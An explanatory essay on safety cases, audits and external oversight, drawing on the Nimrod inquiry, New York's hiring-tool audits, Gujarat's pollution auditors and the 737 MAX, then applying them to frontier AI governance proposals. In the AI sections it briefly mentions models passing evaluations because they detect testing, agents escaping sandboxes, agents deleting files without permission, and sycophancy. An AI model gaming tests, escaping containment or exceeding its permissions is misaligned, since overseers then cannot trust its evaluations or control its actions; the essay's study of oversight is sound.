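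Three organisations had a chance to find the danger from the pipe. BAE Systems listed the pipe as hazard H73 but never assessed it properly. The company left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", H73 among them, but gave the impression at the handover meetings that it had completed the task. The ministry's team didn't read the reports carefully and later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the defence company acting as independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

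Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. If everyone involved already believes a system is safe, they write the safety case to justify that belief. The ministry also needed the aircraft, which it was using heavily in Iraq and Afghanistan, so a finding that it was unsafe would have been very unwelcome.

Thirty years of flying was weaker evidence than it sounds, because much of it came from a different pattern of use. The manufacturer fitted permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling only in about 1989, and the air force began to use the ageing fleet more heavily in the late 1990s. The warnings included a burst hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished.

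*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists a dozen common faults in military safety cases. One is that their writers argue that a system is safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe, which is similar to Leveson's complaint. Another is that the people who operate and repair the equipment have no part in preparing them. Very few people at the Nimrods' own base knew that the safety case existed, though a mechanic who had spent years mopping up fuel leaks might have had useful information about H73.

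Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the armed forces to keep them. He recommended that the forces write the documents themselves, give crews and mechanics a major role, and use the name "risk case" so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. The change of name is probably the least important of these, because a team that expects to find nothing can also write a careless risk case.

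The paperwork also made Haddon-Cave's inquiry possible. Most of the wreckage disappeared, but the hazard list and the reports survived. He could use them to establish who had left H73 open, who had called it tolerable and who had signed without reading. The review criticised ten people individually. Without written records, he would have had to rely on what those people remembered and were willing to say.

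### Checks that could not have failed

Drew Rae and Rob Alexander, in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017), describe safety activities that increase people's confidence more than their knowledge. QinetiQ's signature is a good example because it made the safety case look independently checked, when QinetiQ would have signed regardless of what the reports contained.

You can spot such a check by asking which result would have changed the decision. Suppose 10% of a company's products are dangerous and its reviewer approves everything. An approved product still has a 10% chance of being dangerous. But if managers believe the reviewer catches 70% of the dangerous ones, they will put the chance at about 3% and may drop other precautions, which would leave them less safe than having no reviewer.

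Whole industries can drift into checking this way. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors examine an organisation's own system of controls because inspecting complicated work directly is expensive and takes expertise. They report that the system exists and that staff have filled in its records, and readers easily take this to mean that the work is good. After the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash in London, which killed 31 people, a former railway inspector told the public inquiry that safety audits tended to "chase paper trails". Haddon-Cave recounts that, in the inspector's experience, auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was any good.

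#### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an audit but no particular result. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias each year and must publish a summary. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected at the highest rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and comply with that law, though other laws against discrimination would still apply.

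For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. The researchers could count the employers that complied, but they could not tell how many had broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, and each employer decides for itself whether it does so. A missing report might therefore mean that the employer has no such tool, thinks its tool falls outside the law, or saw a bad result and kept quiet. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

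Not publishing can also be cheaper. By one calculation, fines for ignoring the law would be at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 might help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

The audits that employers did publish also have problems. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 of them. In some, auditors invented applicants and gave them random scores, which reveals nothing about the tool. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, and readers often could not tell how much, if any, came from the employer that posted the report.

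In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9, and another 60 applicants did not state their sex. If all 60 were women and the tool rejected them, the true rate for women would be 45 out of 160, or 28%, and the ratio would be 0.56. When Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of worst-case assumption wherever they had the figures, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the worst case is unlikely. If the applicants with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as the rest, 28% of the ratios would be below 0.8.

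City officials were not finding these problems. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. Officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the responsible department.

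The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It has since gained money, staff and a new research division, and algorithmic decisions are among its priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Better enforcement would help with the bad audits, but it would do less about employers that decide the law doesn't apply to them. One remedy would be to require every large employer to file something, even if only a signed statement that it uses no such tool. Failing to file would then be a violation, and a court could punish a false statement.

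Outsiders know about the random numbers only because the law required the auditors to publish something, and some of them described their method honestly. Before 2023, an applicant or a researcher would usually have had no report to criticise. But Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell from these documents whether discrimination in hiring has gone up or down, which is what most people would want to know.

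### Time spent on paperwork

Paperwork takes time that staff could spend looking for danger. Suppose each update to the dispatch tool requires 25 forms, and each form takes a clinician two hours. In those 50 hours, the clinician could instead review 600 recordings of cardiac-arrest calls at five minutes each. At the tool's original error rate of 1.2%, that would turn up about seven mistakes. The forms are worthwhile only if filling them in, or reading them later, prevents more harm than finding those seven mistakes would.

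The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Haddon-Cave complained that consultants padded such documents to justify their invoices and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. After 200 pages on minor hazards, a reader may only skim the pages on the fuel leak.

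Measurement can also draw attention to the wrong danger. Power warned that people under audit start to shape their work around what auditors can check. On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded, senior managers from BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, were on board, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work. *Management Walk-Arounds* (2011), a study of the visit by the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, describes how the managers concentrated on hazards such as slips, trips and falls. They passed through the drillers' cabin while the crew was discussing odd readings from a test of whether the well was sealed, but did not look into the readings. The crew wrongly concluded that the well was sealed.

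#### Do certified workplaces have fewer injuries?

The best evidence on everyday injuries suggests that companies that take on more safety paperwork do get safer, which we would not expect if paperwork usually displaced real safety work. This evidence concerns OHSAS 18001, a management system standard for workplace safety, as ISO/IEC 42001 is for AI. ISO 45001 has since replaced it. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) matched certified workplaces in the United States with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries and illnesses changed in each group, using certification records from 1995 to 2016 and government injury data.

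Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones, so a simple comparison would have overstated the standard's effect. After allowing for this, the researchers estimated that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20% relative to similar uncertified workplaces. The study covered roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI, which sells such certificates.

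*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) examined survey data from 5,147 Spanish companies and found only a loose connection between certification and accident rates. Certified companies had 0.80 serious accidents per 1,000 employees and the others had 1.27, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rate of fatal accidents was significantly higher at certified companies, at 0.59 per 1,000 employees compared with 0.05. Certification probably didn't cause those deaths. It was more common in dangerous industries, perhaps because companies there face more pressure to show that they take safety seriously.

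The American estimate is better evidence of what certification does, because it tracked changes over time, while the Spanish survey compared companies at a single point in time. The Spanish result matters more to a buyer who wants to know whether a certified supplier is safe. In the United States, safer workplaces tended to seek certification, but in Spain it was more common in riskier industries.

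Neither study measured catastrophes. A management system can reduce common injuries, such as cut hands and bad backs, by making supervisors record each one and fix its cause. Blowouts are too rare for supervisors to learn from in this way. The Deepwater Horizon's crew had an excellent injury record before the blowout that killed 11 of them.

### Which of these failures apply to AI?

Researchers have proposed many ways to document AI systems but have rarely tested whether documentation makes those systems safer. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviewed 37 proposed formats, such as model cards, and found that only eight included evidence from people using the format. Winecoff and Bogen also found 13 further studies and identified four ways documents might help: informing users about risks, helping teams work together, prompting people to think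 about ethics, and encouraging better development practices. All four are plausible, but there is little direct evidence that documents lead to better outcomes.

*Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (Karen Boyd, 2021) reports a small experiment in which 23 participants worked with a deliberately problematic dataset. The 11 who also got a datasheet describing it raised ethical problems earlier and more often. That result is encouraging, but it is less clear that developers will write good documents when nobody makes them. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang and colleagues, 2024) examined about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face and found that developers filled in the training section most consistently and often left out limitations and evaluation results, which someone deciding whether to use a model needs most.

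A mismatch between the documents and the running system is at least as serious for AI as it was for the Nimrod. Winecoff and Bogen note that a component can behave differently in a larger system. A model card may describe the model accurately, but customers use that model with filters, standing instructions and tools that the developer can change overnight, as OpenAI did when it tried to fix GPT-4o. However, every Nimrod aged differently, whereas copies of a model are identical, so a test of one copy applies to the others. Software can also check that the version in use matches the version in the report. The air force had no comparably easy way to keep its paperwork up to date.

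People are most likely to write towards a settled conclusion when their company already depends on the model. If hundreds of engineers have used a new model for a month, whoever writes its risk report is in much the same position as the Nimrod team, because the system is in service and colleagues would hate to lose it. Nobody grounded a Nimrod because of its safety case. But AI developers run far more new tests than BAE Systems did, and some of the results have been unwelcome. OpenAI, for example, slowed work on Astra because of evaluation results.

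Unlike QinetiQ's signature, most AI evaluations can produce a failing result, but they may still miss the hazard that matters. For example, no release test for the GPT-4o update measured sycophancy. A model that detects that it is being tested may also pass for that reason alone.

Null compliance could become a problem for frontier AI too. Google decides when a model has reached a threshold that requires a safety case. An outsider who finds no safety case can't tell whether the model fell short of the threshold, whether Google misjudged it, or whether the document exists and is confidential. California avoids part of this problem by tying its strictest duties to computing power and revenue, which outsiders can at least estimate. New York applied no such external measure to employers.

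The closest AI equivalents to BP's spill plan are plans for recovering from a theft of model weights and for stopping an agent that has escaped its sandbox. Nobody can recall stolen weights, so a company that promises to "contain" a theft has probably written a fantasy document. A developer can easily rehearse stopping an agent, whereas BP could not have staged a seabed blowout to test its boats. For example, OpenAI could raise a false alarm at three in the morning and check whether staff meet its 30-minute limit for dealing with serious alerts.

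AI catastrophes are too rare for anyone to repeat the American injury study on them, but researchers could repeat it for smaller, more frequent failures, such as leaks of customer data or agents deleting files without permission. They could track failures at companies before and after certification to ISO/IEC 42001 and compare them with failures at similar companies that never sought it. They would need counts from outside the companies, because a company that has just learned to keep better records will report more incidents even if it is having fewer.

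## Who should check the evidence, and who should be able to stop a release?

A company that counts its own failures has a reason to undercount them, so regulators often want an outsider to check. But an outside auditor may not help much if the company chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists tested audits in which the company neither chose nor paid the auditor.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

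Since 1996, Gujarat has required certain high-polluting factories to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures what comes out of the chimney and the waste pipe, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The rules included sensible safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

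The audit system still worked badly. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that a factory could often buy an audit for less than the measurements cost, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking them. According to a summary of the research by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true share was 59%.

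The experiment covered 473 factories around two cities for two years. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers and the regulator changed the arrangement in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Other factories reported paying about 24,000.
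- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeats earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new arrangement cut that share by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

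Factories under the new arrangement also polluted less, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because managers expected the regulator to act on accurate reports mainly when a factory was far over the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a factory exceeded the limit more than tenfold.

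Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes, but they argue that each depends on the others. Suppose a factory offers an auditor 20,000 rupees for a false report, and getting caught would cost the auditor 150,000 in future profit. With a one-in-five chance of a repeat visit, the auditor's expected loss is 30,000, which is more than the bribe. If fees are so low that the auditor has only 50,000 to lose, the expected loss falls to 10,000, and the bribe is worth taking. Raising the fee without repeat visits would only increase a dishonest auditor's income.

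The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors. It also concerned something that was easy to measure twice. A government laboratory could rerun a random fifth of an AI evaluator's automated tests quite cheaply, but it could not easily repeat a months-long study of what novices can do with a model. Gujarat also had hundreds of factories, so no single client mattered much to an auditor. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and an evaluator that upsets one could lose a large part of its income.

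### When the manufacturer's staff do the checking

The auditors in Gujarat at least worked for separate firms, whereas the FAA had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could push the nose down based on a single sensor. False readings triggered it on two flights, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

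A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and had called the result catastrophic. Four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this but did not tell the agency. Boeing later made the software much more powerful, and key FAA engineers told investigators they had not known about the change. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure.

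Delegation helps explain why the FAA missed the danger before the first crash, but not why it let the MAX keep flying afterward. In December 2018, its staff estimated that without a fix the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA could have grounded the aircraft, but it relied on a warning to pilots while Boeing worked on the software. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and most other countries followed before the FAA did.

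A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and requires the FAA to check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates work on a critical design feature. The FAA must also approve each employee who acts on its behalf, and the law bans managers from interfering with them, but Boeing still pays their salaries. In 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these employees, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

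The FAA delegates because it does not have enough engineers to check everything itself. An AI regulator would have the same problem, probably to a greater degree. The easiest solution would be to let a developer's own evaluation team certify its models.

### Who could check an AI developer?

Seven kinds of checker are available, and each lacks something.

| Checker | Access | Independence | Skill | Power to halt a release |
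|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal risk officers and auditors | Almost complete | Low, since the company employs them | High | Only if the company gives them a veto |
| The board | Mostly through managers' reports | Depends on who appoints its members | Mixed | Yes |
| Paid outside evaluators | Whatever the contract allows | Low if the company chooses and pays them | High | None |
| Government institutes | Voluntary, unless a law requires it | Independent of the company but not of ministers | High, but few staff | None, unless a law grants it |
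| Whistleblowers | Whatever their jobs let them see | They act against their employer, at some risk to themselves | High | None, but they can prompt others to act |
| Insurers | Whatever the company discloses to get cover | Fairly high, since they pay for losses | Good for familiar losses, poor for new ones | They can refuse cover, which matters if the company needs it |
| Courts | They can order disclosure once a case begins | High | Low, so they rely on expert witnesses | Yes, but usually after harm has occurred |

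The people who know most about a model tend to work for its developer, and those who could stop a release usually depend on others to tell them about problems. Brundage and colleagues (2026) find in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders currently have no reliable way to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate.

Anthropic has tried to connect some of these checkers. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews of Risk Reports, and the company must now brief the trust regularly. In March 2026, Anthropic also published new channels for staff to report breaches of its policy or ask informally whether something might be a breach. The trust therefore has sources of information besides the final report. Unlike in the Gujarat arrangement, though, Anthropic still picks the reviewers, subject to the trust's approval, and nobody repeats a random sample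 of their work. These changes also don't let a reviewer stop a release.

Government institutes are more independent, but they can struggle to get access to models. In 2024, Computer Weekly reported that British MPs had asked the government to name any developer that had refused AISI access to a model. The institute still depends on developers agreeing to work with it. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it says it is not trying to impose requirements on developers. This probably makes developers more willing to cooperate. If a developer and AISI disagree about whether a model is safe, the developer decides whether to release it.

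Whistleblowers can tell other checkers where to look. In October 2026, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told MPs why they had left over safety concerns. The MPs then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Few MPs could have thought to ask about it unaided. But former employees no longer see the company's test results, so their evidence goes out of date quickly.

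Courts are powerful and independent, but a lawsuit may not hold the company at fault liable. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, the Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026) criticises UK law for letting large developers pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. If the dispatch tool failed because of a fault in the underlying model, the family might win damages from the ambulance service while the model's developer paid nothing.

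### Five recent proposals

Several proposals from 2026 would give someone outside the company more access, more power or both.

The UK House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements and wants the government to fill them all. They include the lack of a legal right of access to models, independent checks on safety claims, safety evidence before release, and a power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee treats irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights, as a separate gap that calls for stronger safeguards. It also insists that ministers who answer to Parliament should decide how much risk society accepts. This would take the choice of limit away from developers, which goes further than most laws now in force.

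Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government testing before release, but only for models that define the frontier. Other models would get less outside scrutiny, in proportion to their risk. Legislation would also let governments take escalating measures, from requesting information and extra safeguards to limiting computing power or strengthening public control. Microsoft writes that testing must "inform decisions" about what may proceed. Under that wording, a government could test a model, find a serious problem and still allow its release, much as the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash.

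*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that US federal agencies and national laboratories first define common hazard levels for AI within six months. They would attach required safeguards to each level, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies. The Pentagon already does something similar by stationing staff in its contractors' factories, so that they can find problems while weapons are being built.

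*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives more detail on how resident examiners might work. It borrows the idea from the Federal Reserve, which keeps permanent teams at the largest American banks. The examiners would check whether a developer follows its own safety framework and whether that framework meets federal minimum standards. Only the government could make the second judgement. Development or deployment would pause during any dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate.

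In a scenario ARI wrote to illustrate the plan, an imaginary company gives the government 45 days' notice before using a new model internally. The resident examiners have known about the model for months, but a different federal team comes in to test it. Its specialists test for the same danger at every developer. This division of labour is sensible because the residents learn how one company works in practice, while the specialists can compare companies and have less time to grow close to the staff at any one of them.

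OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. At each successive threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before going further. The proposal depends on agreement between developers. If all of them accepted the same thresholds, a careful developer would no longer fall behind by stopping. The risk of falling behind was Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause.

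OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it does not directly measure whether a model is dangerous or whether people can control it. OpenAI wants the first safety check to assess how well people can monitor the model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has not specified the first threshold, the evidence a developer would need to pass, who would review that evidence, or who could order a pause. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) thinks the proposal amounts to having no limits. That is harsh for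 a first draft, but no developer could break the rule until OpenAI specifies these four things.

| Proposal | Who sets the limit? | Who checks? | What if a model or company falls short? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons committee | The government, answering to Parliament | Independent verifiers, with a legal right of access to models | The government could restrict or halt deployment |
| Microsoft | Governments, building on industry practice | The company, outside assessors and, at the frontier, the government | Measures ranging from extra testing to limits on computing power |
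| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal agencies | Examiners inside the company | Penalties for hiding known risks |
| ARI | A federal regulator, whose standards can never fall | Resident examiners and a separate testing team | A halt, with court review of emergency orders |
| OpenAI | Developers, by agreement | Not specified | The developer should not proceed, but nobody has the job of stopping it |

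Besides relying on agreement between companies, OpenAI called in October for stronger public institutions that could evaluate models before deployment (*Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*). An agreement between developers could substitute for those institutions while governments build them, provided it named a reviewer.

### Objections

#### Capture and scarce expertise

Developers have a reason to influence anyone with the power to approve their models. They may not need to do anything improper, because few people understand frontier models and those people move between jobs. Singer and colleagues say that one contributor to their report on California's law now works at Anthropic and another, an adviser, is at OpenAI. A third has joined the California office that receives reports of AI incidents.

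In Britain, the chair of a public research funding agency took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to keep both positions. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter to the minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The agency does not regulate AI, but a government that tolerated this arrangement at a funding agency might also tolerate it at a regulator.

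ARI proposes rotating examiners, restricting moves between examiners and developers, and passing all fees through a fund that the regulator runs. Rotation is probably the weakest measure, since Gujarat's three-year limit had not kept its auditors honest. The fund is closer to what the experiment tried. ARI also expects that private firms may eventually share the work, and it would let a developer choose one of its own verifiers. This would bring back part of the old problem, because a reputation for leniency would attract clients. ARI would therefore cap the share of a verifier's income that could come from one developer, and would investigate any marked difference between two examinations of the same company. The second measure resembles Gujarat's repeat visits.

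Good conflict-of-interest rules also make hiring harder. If an examiner cannot join a developer for two years after leaving, some of the best candidates will not apply. ARI would offset this with the special pay and hiring powers of a national laboratory. A regulator can also be small when its powers take effect. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began.

#### Delay

A 45-day notice period is long in an industry where rivals are months apart, but much of it can overlap with the developer's own testing, especially if the examiners are already on site. The law also has to specify whether a release can go ahead if the regulator runs out of time, because a regulator with too few staff will approve models by default if it can and block them by default if it can't.

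Frances Kelsey, who led the FDA's review of thalidomide, extended the agency's deadline by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. An official with a grudge could have used the same method against a good drug. For a frontier model, it seems reasonable to make the developer wait for the review to finish when the possible harm is irreversible, and otherwise to allow release once the deadline passes.

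#### An advantage for large companies

If an examination costs 5 million, it takes up 5% of a developer's annual training budget of 100 million, but only 0.05% of a budget of 10 billion. Large companies can also afford to help write the standards, and Microsoft would like governments to build on practices the industry has already adopted.

ARI would exempt most small developers. Its rules would apply only to a company that has started training a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) suggests tiers of regulation and supervised trials for smaller companies. But a threshold based on computing power will gradually exempt dangerous models, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. ARI accepts this and wants the regulator to revise the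 threshold regularly. Each revision will probably bring in smaller companies that find it harder to afford compliance.

#### Politicised approval

A government that can block a release can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. ARI reports that the Trump administration is regularly blocking releases of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. Without stated criteria, developers don't know what would satisfy the government, and the public can't tell whether a release was blocked for safety reasons.

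ARI would let only senior officials in named offices issue an emergency halt. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. These conditions are much better than unexplained bans, but they may be too strict for some of the dangers the power is meant to address. For example, an epidemic that a model might help start in six months may not count as imminent.

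Court review also protects only against political decisions to stop a release, which the company can appeal. If officials allow the release of a dangerous model because its maker is a friend of the government, there is no order to appeal. The FAA's decision to keep the MAX flying also left no order to appeal, whatever its motive. Requiring examiners to publish a short finding before each release would help, because officials who overruled it would have to do so publicly.

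#### Developers beyond the law's reach

The Commons committee notes that companies based in the United States and China build most of the leading models, so British law has limited reach over them. Private agreements have even less. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes starting with contracts that place developers under outside supervision, but concedes that a laboratory facing a costly stop could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. It suggests that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make supervision a condition of doing business. This could keep a company under supervision if it needs their money and computers, but the paper predicts that the most powerful systems will eventually need legislation, including licences.

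Governments have some influence over foreign developers that want to sell to their citizens or rent computers from their companies. Microsoft has proposed requiring computing providers to find out who is renting enough power to train a frontier model. Such measures do little about a state that has its own chips or a company that publishes its model's weights. China could ground the Boeing 737 MAX in its own airspace without waiting for the FAA, but no country can keep a published model out. A government's testers can still examine the weights as soon as they appear and warn hospitals and power companies about what attackers can now do.
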